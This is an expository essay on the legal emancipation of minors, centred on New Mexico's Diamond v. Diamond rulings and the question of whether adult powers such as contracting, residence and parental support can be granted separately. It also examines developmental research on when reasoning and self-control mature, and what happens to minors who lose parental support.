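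Parents can also punish a decision that they cannot legally forbid. Marks describes the seventeen-year-old living at home as still subject to parents' discipline, control of money and withdrawal of affection. A girl may have the right to start therapy but be unable to get there if her father won't drive her. Holt saw that some rights are of little use without others, and his list included any minimum income that the state guaranteed to adults. Without such an income, a child who used her right to leave home would need someone else to support her.

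Fitzgerald argues that the most urgent problems in children's lives are poverty and the loss of parental care, and that legal freedom does little about either. Granting powers separately at least avoids making the loss of parental care worse, because a mother who is furious at finding her daughter's antibiotics still has to house and feed her.

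## Can the powers of adulthood be separated?

Jhette Diamond, a sixteen-year-old in New Mexico, wanted both an adult's legal powers and her mother's financial support, and a trial judge granted them. Judge Linda Vanzi, writing for the state's Court of Appeals in *Diamond v. Diamond* (2010), held that the law did not allow this combination. The state's Supreme Court unanimously held that it was allowed in *Diamond v. Diamond* (2012), in an opinion by Justice Patricio Serna.

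### What Jhette could not do as a minor

Jhette had worked since she was 11, including several years as a restaurant server. She testified that one evening when she was 13, her mother's boyfriend threw her mother against a bed, and Jhette drove her mother to hospital. He later came back, forced his way in and threw Jhette over a couch. Jhette told her mother that she didn't want him in their home again. Her mother moved in with him instead, leaving Jhette in a trailer with no water, gas or electricity.

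After her eviction from the trailer, Jhette stayed with neighbours, then with a neighbour's brother, where she paid towards the rent. Finally, a couple took her in for free so she could concentrate on school. Vanzi records that she had a 4.0 grade average and worked 30 to 35 hours a week.

She petitioned for emancipation in January 2007, just after turning 16. She had been paying her own expenses for about two years, but she had trouble getting medical insurance, seeing her school reports and applying for a driver's permit because each required a parent's consent. Emancipation would also let her open a bank account.

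Jhette's mother missed the first hearing and later complained that she had not had proper notice. At a second hearing she argued that Jhette was too immature, but could not think of an example when the judge asked for one. New Mexico, unlike California, doesn't require parents to have accepted that the minor lives elsewhere, so the mother's opposition alone could not defeat the petition. The judge declared Jhette emancipated "in all respects", except that she kept her right to support.

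In February 2008, Jhette asked the court to make her mother pay. The court eventually entered judgment for $15,278, covering March 2005 to May 2009, when Jhette finished high school. Of this, $13,640 was for the period before emancipation and $1,638 was the balance for the period after. The amount in dispute for the later period was larger than $1,638, because a hearing officer had recommended $390 a month from March 2008, or $5,850 over the fifteen months to May 2009. The mother had presumably paid some of this already, because the court had ordered deductions from her retirement benefit, which was her only income.

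### The Act's nine purposes

New Mexico passed its Emancipation of Minors Act in 1981 and moved it into the state's Children's Code in 1995. A judge may emancipate a minor of 16 or older who willingly lives apart from parents or guardian and manages his or her own financial affairs, if this serves the minor's best interests. The minor then counts as over the age of majority for "one or more" of these purposes:

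- consenting to medical, dental or psychiatric care without the parents' consent, knowledge or liability
- making a binding contract
- suing and being sued in his or her own name
- the minor's right to support by the parents
- the parents' rights to the minor's earnings and to control the minor
- establishing his or her own residence
- buying or selling land and buildings
- ending the parents' liability for harm the minor causes, with exceptions for motor vehicle law and for cases where the minor acts as someone's agent
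- enrolling in any school or college

Six of the nine entries give the minor a power. Under the entry on support, the minor loses the right to be supported by her parents, because she counts as an adult for that purpose and adults normally have no such right. The other two end the parents' rights or their liability.

The list doesn't name any of the things Jhette had trouble with. A bank account and an insurance policy are contracts, so the power to contract would probably have covered them. School reports might come under enrolment or parental control, and it is unclear which entry would have satisfied the office that issues driver's permits. If Jhette had asked for only two or three powers, she would have had to guess which ones each office would accept. An order covering everything except support avoided that problem.

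### The Court of Appeals: a list of consequences

Vanzi upheld the $13,640 because Jhette was an unemancipated child when her mother stopped supporting her. The remaining issue was the support awarded for the period after emancipation.

Vanzi first looked at the state's child-support statutes. They let a court order support for an emancipated child if the child was emancipated only by age, is under 19 and is still in high school, or if the parties agreed in writing to continue support. Neither condition applied to Jhette when the judge emancipated her.

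Vanzi called the Emancipation of Minors Act "not a model of clarity". To qualify for emancipation, a minor must be managing her own financial affairs. But if a judge could choose among the nine purposes, he could emancipate a minor and still let her parents control her and collect her wages. Vanzi found this paradoxical, because a minor who cannot keep her wages is not managing her own finances. She thought a minor who receives financial support from her parents is not managing her own finances either.

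To avoid the paradox, Vanzi read the nine purposes as a list of what emancipation does in various circumstances rather than as "a menu of options". If a minor has been receiving support, emancipation ends it, and if her parents have been taking her wages, it ends that too. Vanzi relied on the Act's stated aim of giving a clear statement of emancipation "and its consequences", and on a provision that makes a declaration conclusive evidence of emancipation. She also cited *Mason v. Mason* (1973), in which the state's Supreme Court said that marriage and other conditions could emancipate a child and so relieve a parent of the duty of support.

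Her argument about wages is convincing. If Jhette's mother could have collected her daughter's restaurant pay, it would make little sense to say that Jhette managed her own money. The argument about support is much weaker, because a university student whose parents send her $500 a month can still pay her own rent and budget for food. Vanzi's reading also makes the phrase "one or more" hard to explain, since a legislature that wanted every emancipated minor to have the same status could have just listed the nine effects.

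### The Supreme Court: "one or more" means what it says

Serna began with the phrase "one or more" purposes, which in ordinary English means that a minor may be emancipated for one purpose, all nine or any number in between. The phrase appears three times in the Act, and Serna gave most weight to the provision that requires a judge to state "one or more purposes" in the declaration. A judge would have no reason to name the purposes if every declaration covered all of them.

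The bill's history is even better evidence. As introduced in 1981, the bill treated an emancipated minor as an adult "for the purpose of" the nine matters, which is close to Vanzi's reading. The legislature replaced those words with "one or more of the following purposes". It also added the best-interests test, let judges refuse a petition that met the other requirements, and required them to record their findings and the purposes they had chosen. These changes all gave judges more room to fit an order to the minor.

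Serna then addressed the paradox by reasoning that managing one's financial affairs means obtaining income and paying for necessities, which doesn't require complete self-sufficiency. Courts often award support to a former spouse without suggesting that the person cannot handle money. The Act also lets an emancipated minor keep public benefits she was already entitled to in her own right. On Vanzi's reading, Jhette would have been managing her finances if the state had helped her but not if her mother had, and Serna saw no reason why the source of the money should matter. Jhette had in any case been supporting herself, and her mother was not providing the support she owed her.

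The mother's lawyer argued that a limited order could produce absurd results, such as a minor who was free of her parents' control but could not establish a residence. New Mexico courts depart from a statute's wording when it leads to absurdity. Serna replied that some limited orders were sensible, such as one that only let a minor consent to medical care or enrol in college. A judge must choose what is best for the minor, and the "mere possibility" that a judge might choose badly was no reason to ignore the legislature's words. This answers the objection as an argument about what the statute means, though a judge could still write an absurd order.

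Serna also compared other states' laws:

| State | What happens to parental support after emancipation by a court, on Serna's account |
|---|---|
| California | Ends, along with the other disabilities on a fixed list |
| Vermont | Ends, because the order makes the minor an adult for all purposes |
| Nevada | Ends unless the judge's decree provides otherwise |
| Montana | Does not end automatically |
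| Michigan | Continues by law |

Serna used these examples only to illustrate how far states differ, and they could not show what New Mexico's legislature had meant. They do show that states can choose whether emancipation ends support. Michigan has combined adult powers with continued support since 1989, so this is at least workable as law. California's courts have defended the opposite choice. In 2000, one of its appeals courts said that letting judges pick among the consequences of emancipation would leave different emancipated minors "holding different adult powers", which the legislature had wanted to prevent.

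New Mexico's courts had already recognized a partial emancipation in *Fevig v. Fevig* (1977). Two girls had left their father's home after conflict with him and his new wife, and moved in with their older sister. A trial judge found that they had emancipated themselves and that neither parent had to support them. The state Supreme Court reversed, holding that the parents had lost their right to discipline the girls but still had to support them. *Fevig* is therefore much closer to Jhette's case than *Mason* is. *Having Their Cake and Eating It Too?* calls *Diamond* the first case of its kind. That is true of emancipation under a statute, but *Fevig* had reached a similar result under the common law 35 years earlier.

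Serna's reading of the Act is the better one for court declarations, but it fits less well with the part that also treats married minors and those on active duty as emancipated. They too count as adults for "one or more" purposes, but no judge has chosen which, because they don't need a declaration. Vanzi's list of automatic consequences would easily cover them, while Serna's opinion leaves open whether a married sixteen-year-old counts as an adult for all nine purposes.

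### Which powers depend on one another

Both courts worried about combinations that make no sense, but neither gave judges a way to recognise them beyond asking what is best for the minor. It is more useful to ask what each item on the list needs to work. Some powers are useful alone, while others are little use without a second power. Some items are rights that depend on another person's duty, so a judge cannot change either without changing the other.

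Consent to medical care can be separated from the Act's other eight purposes. A sixteen-year-old who agrees to have a tooth removed doesn't need the power to sell a house or sue in her own name, and the dentist can treat her as soon as she consents. She may have trouble paying, though, because the Act's entry on medical care also removes her parents' liability.

The power to establish a residence depends on at least one other item, the end of parental control. If the minor's parents keep their right to control her, they can tell her to come home, and her right to live elsewhere means little. A judge who grants the residence power should therefore end parental control as well. The mother's lawyer described the reverse mistake.

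A minor who wants to rent will usually also need the power to contract, because minors' contracts are voidable in New Mexico as well, according to FindLaw's *New Mexico Legal Ages Laws*. Jhette, however, was living with a couple who charged her no rent, so she could have used a right to choose her residence without signing anything.

Jhette could have a right to support only if someone had a duty to pay it, so no order could preserve her right while releasing her mother from that duty. Older law also tied the duty of support to the parent's claim on the child's wages. In an 1856 New Hampshire case that Serna quotes, the court called the duty and the claim "correlative" and said that when one ended, the other did too.

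That second link is less strict than the first. It was an exchange, and courts can require a parent to keep her side of it even when she no longer gets anything back, as the court in *Fevig* had done with discipline. Under Jhette's order, her mother lost all claim to Jhette's wages and still had to pay.

Whether a parent should still owe support depends on why the minor left. Jhette's mother had left her without heat or water and kept seeing the man who attacked her, so it was fair to make the mother pay. A father has a much stronger objection to paying if his daughter leaves a safe home because she dislikes his rules, as happened in *Roe v. Doe*. The New Mexico Act tells the judge to consider the minor's best interests and doesn't mention fairness to the parent. Since more money is nearly always better for the minor, a judge who followed that test literally would almost never end support.

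The same approach also shows where Vanzi was right. Leaving the parents' claim to wages in place would undermine the finding that the minor managed her own finances, so a court should end that claim whenever it emancipates a working minor. The Act makes this choice unnecessarily crude by putting earnings and control in a single entry. A young actor who only wanted to protect his pay would also have to end his parents' control over him, unless the judge wrote a more precise order than the list provides.

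### Requirements that the judge cannot separate

*Diamond* lets judges grant some of the effects of emancipation without the others, but a minor who wants even one power must still be 16, live apart from her parents and manage her own money. Serna gives the example of a minor emancipated only to consent to medical care. A girl who lives at home and wants to see a therapist without telling her father would not qualify. She would have to move out first, although moving out has nothing to do with whether she understands the treatment. Montana's law is more flexible about money, because the amount a minor must have depends on the powers she asks for.

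This limits what *Diamond* can prove about separating adult powers. Jhette had already shown that she could handle nearly all of them, and the court only had to decide whether she could keep one of a child's protections. The case is good evidence that support can continue after the other parts of minority end, but much weaker evidence about a minor who is ready for one adult power and still needs her parents for everything else.

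### Court forms after the ruling

Some New Mexico courts were slow to change their forms. The Second Judicial District Court's *Declaration of Emancipation* (2015), a Bernalillo County form revised three years after Serna's opinion, listed all nine purposes and declared that the person "should no longer be considered a minor". It had no space for choosing among the purposes, although a lawyer could have drafted a different order. The matching *Petition for Declaration of Emancipation* (2015) required the minor to state that she had received no financial support from her parents.

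The Second Judicial District Court revised both forms in October 2025. The *Declaration of Emancipation* (2025) has a box for each purpose and a line for any rights the minor keeps. The new *Petition for Declaration of Emancipation* (2025) has a space for details of work and financial support, and no longer includes a statement that the parents have given nothing. But the *Petition for Emancipation Instructions* (2025) still define emancipation as freeing parents from their obligations to the minor, so a minor who read only that definition would not know she could ask to keep support.

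The Sixth Judicial District Court's *Pro Se Forms* (2023), for people without lawyers, let both the minor and the judge tick individual purposes for emancipation. They also include a statement for each parent to sign, saying the parent does not intend to provide any further support.

A more serious problem is that one of the tick boxes, "right to support by his/her parents", is listed among the purposes for which the minor wants to count as an adult, so ticking it gives up support. A sixteen-year-old filling in the form alone could easily tick it because she wants to keep the support, and a judge who didn't ask her about it might sign the order. The court could prevent this by rewording the box to say that the parents' duty of support ends.

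The law has stayed the same. Justia's *Section 32A-21-5* (2024) shows no amendment to the nine purposes since 1995, and its notes on court decisions cite only *Diamond*. Counsel Stack's *N.M. Stat. Ann. § 32A-21-4* (2026) lists the same conditions for emancipation that Jhette had to meet. The State Bar of New Mexico's notes on child support still cite Vanzi's decision for the rule that emancipation relieves a parent of support, and describe it as reversed "on other grounds". That is misleading, because the Supreme Court decided that very issue, whether support could survive a court's declaration.

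### What remains unsettled outside New Mexico

Serna interpreted three words in one state's statute, and his ruling does not bind courts in other states. California judges cannot follow it because their statute imposes the whole list. Pennsylvania forbids courts to order support for an emancipated child. A Nevada judge can preserve support but has to say so in the decree. Montana's statute is the most similar to the one Serna interpreted, and a judge there could adopt his reasoning despite the legal aid leaflet's warning about support.

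It is also unclear how other authorities would treat a minor who is an adult for only some purposes. The Social Security Administration notes that Arizona recognises an emancipation from another state if the minor is at least 16. Jhette would have met that condition, but the rule doesn't settle whether an Arizona court would also have recognised the support she had kept.

Federal benefits raise a similar difficulty. When the Social Security Administration decides whether to pay a child's benefits to someone else on the child's behalf, it treats a child who is "no longer subject to parental control" as emancipated. In its survey, the agency warns that limited orders in Louisiana and Montana might not meet this test. An order like Jhette's probably would, because it ended her mother's control and preserved only her mother's duty to pay. A minor emancipated only for medical consent would probably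 fail the test, so her benefits could still go to the parent she had left.

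## Do the abilities that adult life requires arrive together?

A New Mexico judge may grant a minor some adult powers and withhold others, but there would be little reason to do so if minors became ready for all of them at about the same age. Psychologists have studied this question mainly by comparing two kinds of ability. "Cold" cognition is reasoning with time to think and without strong feelings. "Hot" cognition is judgment under emotion, time pressure or the influence of other people, and it depends heavily on self-control. A sixteen-year-old might work out at home that she cannot afford a $300-a-month car loan, then sign for it the next day because the dealer says the offer ends tonight and her friends are waiting.

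### Reasoning and self-control

The distinction became important in law because the American Psychological Association seemed to have argued both sides. Scott recounts in *The Legal Construction of Adolescence* (2000) that the association told the US Supreme Court in a 1987 abortion case that adolescents could think through future consequences as well as adults. In 2005 the association argued that offenders under 18 were too immature for the death penalty. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues defended both positions in *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009). They reasoned that a girl deciding about an abortion usually has time to think and to talk to a doctor, whereas adolescents often commit crimes on impulse and with friends.

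Researchers tested 935 people aged 10 to 30 in five parts of the United States. The cognitive tasks covered working memory, repeating digits backwards and producing words quickly. Questionnaires about impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, thinking ahead and resistance to friends' influence measured what the researchers called psychosocial maturity. Cognitive scores levelled off at about age 16. Psychosocial scores differed little between ages 10 and 17, then rose into the twenties.

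An earlier study, *Juveniles’ Competence to Stand Trial* (Grisso, Steinberg and colleagues, 2003), used a task closer to a real legal one. It compared 927 adolescents with 466 young adults, recruited from custody and from ordinary communities, on a standard test of the abilities a defendant needs. Those aged 15 and under did worse than the young adults, which is consistent with reasoning reaching an adult level at about 16.

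Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, repeated the comparison with 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 from cities in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Jordan, Kenya and Sweden. They measured cognitive capacity much as in 2009. For psychosocial maturity, they combined a questionnaire on resistance to friends' influence with three tasks:

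- choosing between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later
- a card game in which some decks lose money over time, scored by how far players learned to avoid them
- a planning puzzle, scored by how long players waited before the first move

In the combined sample, cognitive capacity changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity kept rising. Cognitive capacity followed roughly this pattern in every country except Jordan, but the pattern for psychosocial maturity varied much more between countries. In the United States, it rose through the teens and levelled off in the twenties. In Colombia, it rose until the mid-twenties and then fell. In seven countries, it rose steadily across the whole age range, and in Jordan and Kenya it had no clear relation to age.

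The gap between the two abilities is therefore common, but its timing is not universal. A steady rise to age 30 also gives a legislature no obvious age to choose, because maturation does not level off before then.

Icenogle and colleagues recommend an age limit of 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or later for decisions where immature self-control could do harm. They say that developmental science should "inform, but not dictate" the law. Even 18 may be too low for the second kind of decision, since Scott, Bonnie and Steinberg report in *Young Adulthood as a Transitional Legal Category* that, under some conditions, people aged 18 to 21 are more like younger adolescents than like older adults in their impulsivity.

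The main weakness of this evidence is that the "hot" tests put people under little emotional or social pressure. Staff tested each person in the 2019 study individually, with no friends or salesman present. A questionnaire measures how well a fifteen-year-old thinks she resists her friends, which may differ from how well she resists them at a party. The studies also compared different people at different ages, so they couldn't track how any one person's self-control developed.

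### How closely mental skills develop together

There is more evidence on the cognitive abilities. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Executive function means the mental skills that people use to pursue a goal, such as planning, holding information in mind, switching between tasks and suppressing an automatic response. The datasets contained 23 measures from 17 tasks. In one task, participants had to stop their eyes from moving towards a target.

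Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues estimated the shape of development from the data, whereas earlier researchers had often assumed one, such as a straight line. They then checked at intervals of a tenth of a year whether performance was still changing. On 20 of the 23 measures, performance changed reliably with age. Most of the improvement came between ages 10 and 15, with smaller gains from 15 to 18, and performance settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

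This is later than the plateau at 16 in the other studies, but the disagreement is smaller than it sounds because the gains after 15 were modest. Some of it comes from how researchers classify the tasks, since the boundary between reasoning and self-control is partly their choice. The 2019 study counted hesitation before a planning puzzle as psychosocial maturity, whereas the 2023 analysis counted performance on a very similar puzzle as executive function.

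The 2023 results also count against the idea that every ability matures on its own schedule. The measures followed much the same curve, and a general process shared across tasks accounted well for the changes with age. If planning, memory and impulse suppression mature more or less together, their development does not support a different age for each of the nine purposes in New Mexico's statute, and two or three age limits would fit it better.

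However, *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions in late adolescence* cites a meta-analysis by Romine and Reynolds which found that planning and verbal fluency kept improving into early adulthood. Verbal fluency was one of the three cognitive measures in the 2019 study, so a plateau in the combined score could hide continued growth in that measure.

*Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, a newer study, followed Chinese adolescents between 10 and 18. From age 11, their scores separated into three components: suppressing responses, switching tasks and updating memory. From about 15, the first two merged. At 13, when the components are still separate, an adolescent can be good at one and poor at another, so a single test of her thinking would not capture all three. But the finding concerns how the skills relate to each other, not when each reaches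 an adult level, and it doesn't overturn the larger pattern.

### What an average cannot show about one petitioner

A judge has to decide about one minor, and age is a poor guide to one person's self-control. According to the economist James Heckman's teaching slides on the work of Icenogle and colleagues, age accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in psychosocial maturity. At that level, the older of two randomly chosen participants would have the higher score only about 60 percent of the time, and many sixteen-year-olds must have scored above many 25-year-olds.

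Development can also be uneven within one person. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* compared adolescents of the same age whose bones differed in maturity. Those with more mature bones had better working memory and processed information faster, but verbal ability was associated with age in years, regardless of bone maturity. A late-developing sixteen-year-old might therefore explain her plans to a judge well and still have trouble keeping several bills in mind at once.

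*Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children through three rounds of testing between the ages of 11 and 18. Its index estimated their age to within about ten months from their inhibitory control, risky decision-making and processing of emotion. That accuracy is impressive for research, but a judge could learn from it only that a petitioner performs like a typical seventeen-year-old, not whether a typical seventeen-year-old can keep a flat.

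None of these studies checked whether people with higher scores were better at paying rent, holding a job or following medical treatment. The test of defendants' abilities comes closest to a practical task, though it concerns a courtroom. Scott cites Weithorn and Campbell (1982) as evidence that older minors reason well enough to make competent decisions about medical treatment. But that study used hypothetical cases, and a fourteen-year-old who reasons well about an imaginary patient's diabetes may still skip her own injections when she stays with friends.

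Living alone probably requires both kinds of ability every week. A tenant needs to work out a budget, which she can do slowly, but she also needs to say no when friends want to move in and keep her job when her boss provokes her. For an emancipation petition, a record of paid bills is better evidence than any of these tests, because it shows the minor already doing what the judge worries she can't do. Jhette Diamond had a record of about two years, but minors who have not been able to leave home usually have none.

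Legal powers also don't divide neatly into hot and cold in this research, because the same kind of decision can be made calmly or under stress. A patient might consent to surgery calmly over several weeks or while frightened in an emergency department. A tenant can decide about a lease more calmly after taking it home overnight. The law can sometimes change the circumstances instead of withholding the power. When Scott wrote, California let minors drive, but not after midnight without an adult. A compulsory waiting period before a large loan would similarly give the borrower time to calm down.

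### Scott's case for a general line

Elizabeth Scott, a law professor who worked with Steinberg on several of these projects, accepts that a general age of majority misdescribes many adolescents. Most can reason as well as adults before they turn 18 but are still legally children. She argues that a general age still works well for most purposes, as long as legislatures make exceptions where they have a good reason.

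Scott first argues that most minors lose little by waiting. A sixteen-year-old seldom urgently needs to sign contracts, and her parents have to support her in the meantime. Scott also thinks parents are more willing to meet their obligations if they keep their authority. A single age is also clear to outsiders. Setting separate ages for many activities would require many judgments about maturity and produce more uncertainty and error, and assessing each minor individually would be the most expensive approach.

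Her main example of individual assessment is the hearing at which a pregnant minor could ask a judge, instead of her parents, to approve an abortion. About 1,300 minors petitioned in Massachusetts between 1981 and 1983, and judges found 90 percent of them mature. They decided that an abortion without parental consent was in the best interests of all but one of the rest. The girl they refused went to a neighbouring state. In Utah, by contrast, a judge found that a seventeen-year-old who was a good student lacked "experience, perspective and judgment", and turned her down.

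The Massachusetts hearings delayed medical care and changed almost nothing. The Utah case suggests that where hearings did matter, the outcome could depend on which judge a girl got. Judges also disagree about minors' readiness in cases that don't involve abortion, as a trial judge and an appeals court did about a sixteen-year-old in *Bonnie P.* They might still agree more about whether a minor can manage a bank account, because abortion is an unusually divisive subject.

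The exceptions that Scott defends mostly don't depend on anyone's maturity. Examples include laws that let minors consent to treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and laws in some states that make divorced parents pay towards college after their child turns 18. When the age of majority fell from 21 in the 1970s, many courts concluded that child support must end at 18 too, even though many people are still in high school at that age. Extending support treats young people as dependent in that respect and as adults in others.

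Hamilton (2016), in *Adulthood in Law and Culture*, replies that the number of exceptions shows the general line no longer works. She would abolish the presumptive age of majority and set a rule for each context, using developmental research alongside the usual policy considerations. She bases this partly on evidence that young people reliably gain different capacities at different stages. She argues that legislatures could manage this because they already make many such rules.

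Setting a separate fixed age for each power only partly answers the complaint that granting powers one at a time is hard to administer. A legislature sets the age for leases once, but landlords, clinics and banks have to know which age applies every time a young person comes in, though they can check the person's age on an identity card. Uneven development is a good argument for several fixed ages, but a weaker one for several hearings or for individual assessment under *Gillick*, because a judge or doctor may misjudge a minor's ability as easily as a legislature misjudges the average.

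Scott and Hamilton are also closer than they first appear, since both would allow different ages for different purposes. They disagree about what should happen when the legislature has said nothing. Scott's answer, a general age of majority, is safer because it would still protect a fifteen-year-old from, for example, a new kind of loan that no statute covers.

### One threshold or three: an invented example

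Suppose a minor is ready to consent to medical care at 15, to control her wages at 17 and to borrow money at 19. These ages are invented, and no study has measured readiness for these powers. If she gets all three powers at 17, she gets control of her wages on time, medical consent two years late and the power to borrow two years early.

Three separate tests could match each date exactly if they made no errors. If each test gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the chance of at least one error is 27.1 percent.

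The tests still look better for this minor, since a single exit at 17 is certain to get two powers wrong. Even if every mistaken test granted a power two years too early or too late, the total error would average 0.6 years (three tests, each with a 10 percent chance of a two-year mistake), against four years for the single exit. But for a minor who was ready for all three powers at 17, the single exit would make no errors, while the three tests would still carry a 27.1 percent risk of at least one. The comparison depends on how far apart the abilities arrive, which is known only in broad terms from the developmental studies.

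It also depends on treating every year of error as equally bad. A year without the power to consent to antibiotics may cause embarrassment or an untreated infection, while a year of borrowing too early may leave debts that last a decade. The table shows the total years of error for a single exit at three ages, including ordinary majority at 18, first with every year weighted equally and then with each year of premature borrowing counted as five times as harmful as any other.

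| All powers at | Medical consent | Wages | Borrowing | Total, equal costs | Total, early borrowing × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | On time | 2 years early | 4 years early | 6 | 22 |
| 17 | 2 years late | On time | 2 years early | 4 | 12 |
| 18 | 3 years late | 1 year late | 1 year early | 5 | 9 |

Emancipation at 17 is better than waiting for majority if all harms are weighted equally, but worse if harm from borrowing counts five times as much. The factor of five is also invented, but the decision requires some judgment of this kind, and a court that asks only whether a minor is "ready" makes that judgment without stating it.

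Errors in the example would probably not be independent, because the same judge might hear all three questions and the same charming testimony could mislead her each time. If the three tests always went wrong together, the chance of any error would be 10 percent, but every error would affect all three powers. Real tests could easily be wrong more than 10 percent of the time, and nobody could calculate the true rate without an agreed way of telling who was ready.

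Hearings also take time and money, and some powers are of little use without others. In most states, the borrowing test could not delay the power to borrow until 19, because a minor becomes an adult at 18 whatever the test shows. People also don't become ready to borrow on a particular birthday, and a seventeen-year-old who handles a $200 overdraft sensibly may still be ruined by a $20,000 loan.

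## What happens to minors who leave parental support all at once

The harm from premature emancipation depends mainly on who pays for the minor's rent and food afterwards. In California the minor usually pays, because a declaration of emancipation ends her right to parental support.

A right to unpaid support has value because a court can enforce it later, so a sixteen-year-old whose father has paid nothing for years may be giving up more than she thinks. Most of the money Jhette Diamond won from her mother in New Mexico was unpaid support from the years before her emancipation. In California, the claim of a minor in her position would stop growing on the day she was declared emancipated.

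An emancipated minor would also leave the child-welfare system. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Emancipated Juveniles* lists emancipated minors as exempt from the law that lets a juvenile court protect children whose parents abuse or neglect them. That law is the usual way into foster care. The county may have to find a home for an unemancipated sixteen-year-old who has nowhere safe to sleep, but an emancipated one has to look for help as a homeless adult would.

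Public benefits don't automatically replace parental support, since a California declaration of emancipation brings no new entitlement to welfare. Michigan's rules are more generous. Emancipated minors there can apply in their own names for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), cash assistance and food assistance, according to Michigan Legal Help, though they still have to qualify. Joel Swazo, quoted in *Statutory Process for Emancipation* by the advocacy groups National Homelessness Law Center and True Colors United, says that missing documents keep young people from getting help, and that some programmes accept them only when they are about to lose their housing.

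The remaining source of income is wages. *Parent and Child* warns that some employers are reluctant to hire emancipated minors because they don't understand their legal position, that banks may doubt emancipated minors can repay a loan, and that child-labour laws may still limit their hours. At a hypothetical $15 an hour, a minor who works 20 hours a week around school would make $1,300 a month before tax. At 35 hours she would make about $2,275 but have much less time for school.

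### Sanger and Willemsen's study

Sanger and Willemsen studied emancipation in two northern California counties to find out why minors use it to change their relationship with their parents. Their 1992 article treats emancipation as another way to remove children from homes where they are in conflict with their parents. This differs from the usual picture of a capable teenager who has outgrown supervision.

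*Parent and Child* reports that many of the minors described significant abuse by one or both parents before they were emancipated. Afterwards they found life uncertain and lonely, felt insecure, and had mixed feelings about what they had done. Of 18 minors in the study, 14 left high school before graduating. But *Parent and Child* places the study in San Diego, at the other end of the state from the counties that Sanger and Willemsen describe, so its other details need some caution too.

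The dropout figure, though alarming, is weak evidence. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of emancipated minors, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55 to 91 percent. There is also no comparison group. A girl who ran away from a violent home at 15 and took a full-time job may have stopped attending school before she saw a judge. *Parent and Child* reports a "strong correlation" between emancipation and dropping out, but establishing one requires knowing how many similar minors dropped out while still under their parents' control.

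The most useful comparison would be between minors whose petitions succeeded and minors with similar incomes and family histories whose petitions failed. Comparing emancipated minors with ordinary high school students would mostly measure the effects of a bad home. The findings on loneliness have the same problem, since someone who has just left an abusive parent would probably feel insecure in a foster home too.

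The study is also more than thirty years old. The minors left home under the 1978 California law, which still has much the same legal effects, but they paid the rents and earned the wages of their time. *Parent and Child* still relied on the study in 2021 to describe how emancipated minors live. The study is reasonable evidence that some minors had good reasons to leave and then had a hard time. Both facts matter to a judge, since refusing a petition because living alone will be hard does not make the parents' home safer.

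Sanger and Willemsen also observed that minors may not grasp "the complete meaning of adult legal status", which *Parent and Child* gives as one reason courts refuse petitions. A judge can quickly explain that support will end, but it is harder to get a healthy sixteen-year-old to think about who will pay if she breaks her leg and can't work for two months.

Some states try to protect a minor's schooling. Vermont requires a petitioner to have a diploma or its equivalent, or to be earning passing grades in a court-approved educational programme. This screens out minors who have already dropped out, but it does much less for a girl with good grades who finds, three months after the order, that she must work another ten hours a week to pay her rent.

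### Parents who want the child to leave

A minor who petitions for emancipation may be acting on a parent's idea. *Parent and Child* quotes a 2007 article by S. Elise Kert, who wrote that "much of the interest in the emancipation process comes from the parents". Kert described parents of uncontrollable teenagers as feeling frightened and guilty, and thought they might deserve a legal remedy once they had tried everything else.

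Michigan's experience in the 1980s shows how badly emancipation can work. Staff at runaway shelters told the Michigan House Legislative Analysis Section that they were seeing more "throwaways", children whose parents had banned them from the house. Some parents had just put the child out. Others had tried to use emancipation to end their legal obligations, which in many counties took only a statement filed with the county clerk. The law said that a minor who in fact depended on parents for support did not become emancipated, but a clerk who accepts a form doesn't check whether the minor is dependent.

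The scale of the problem is uncertain. The House analysts wrote that the number was "apparently" rising, and the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency (1988) described its evidence as anecdotal. Still, the legislature didn't need a precise count to see that a parent could exploit a weakness in the procedure itself.

In Michigan today, only the minor can petition a court for emancipation, and the parents still owe support afterwards. A parent's objection can block the petition only if that parent supports the minor financially. A father who has put his daughter out of the house therefore can't use the court to stop paying, and he can't block her petition while he pays nothing. But under Michigan's Emancipation of Minors Act, the duty of support ends when emancipation happens automatically, for example through marriage or active military service, unless a court orders otherwise.

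California also lets only the minor file, but a parent there has more to gain from persuading her to do so. The requirement that parents accept her living elsewhere doesn't protect her, because a mother who wants her daughter gone will readily sign the consent form. The judge must also find that the daughter is living apart willingly, but if her mother changed the locks and a friend's family took her in, she may well say, perhaps truthfully, that she prefers living there.

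Groups that work on youth homelessness nevertheless want states to offer emancipation. The National Homelessness Law Center and True Colors United give a state the top score of 1 if a minor can start the process, half a point if a process exists but the minor can't start it, and zero if the state has no such law. They subtract half a point if the process doesn't allow a waiver of notice to parents. The scores measure the minor's control over the procedure, not whether she keeps parental support, so California can score as high as Michigan.

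### Proposals to continue support

Cataldo (2014), in *Safe Haven*, proposes that judges be able to emancipate minors who seek it because of abuse, neglect, abandonment or domestic violence, and also order their parents to keep paying child support. The amount would follow the state's ordinary child-support guidelines, payments would stop at majority, and the parents would not be responsible for debts the minor took on after the order. Cataldo also drafted a model statute.

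At the time, according to Cataldo, 28 states had a procedure for minors to petition for emancipation, and nearly half of those ended the parents' duty of support. In her view, these laws especially endanger maltreated minors. These minors have the same trouble as anyone else finding a cheap flat, and some also have mental illness caused by the maltreatment.

Judge Vanzi's objection in *Diamond*, that a minor who receives support from her parents isn't managing her own finances, applies to this proposal too. But a minor who can cover her usual expenses may still be unable to cover an unexpected one. Suppose she takes home $1,300 a month and spends $1,250. A $600 dental bill would use up a year's savings. With the $390 a month that a hearing officer recommended for Jhette Diamond, she could pay it in two months.

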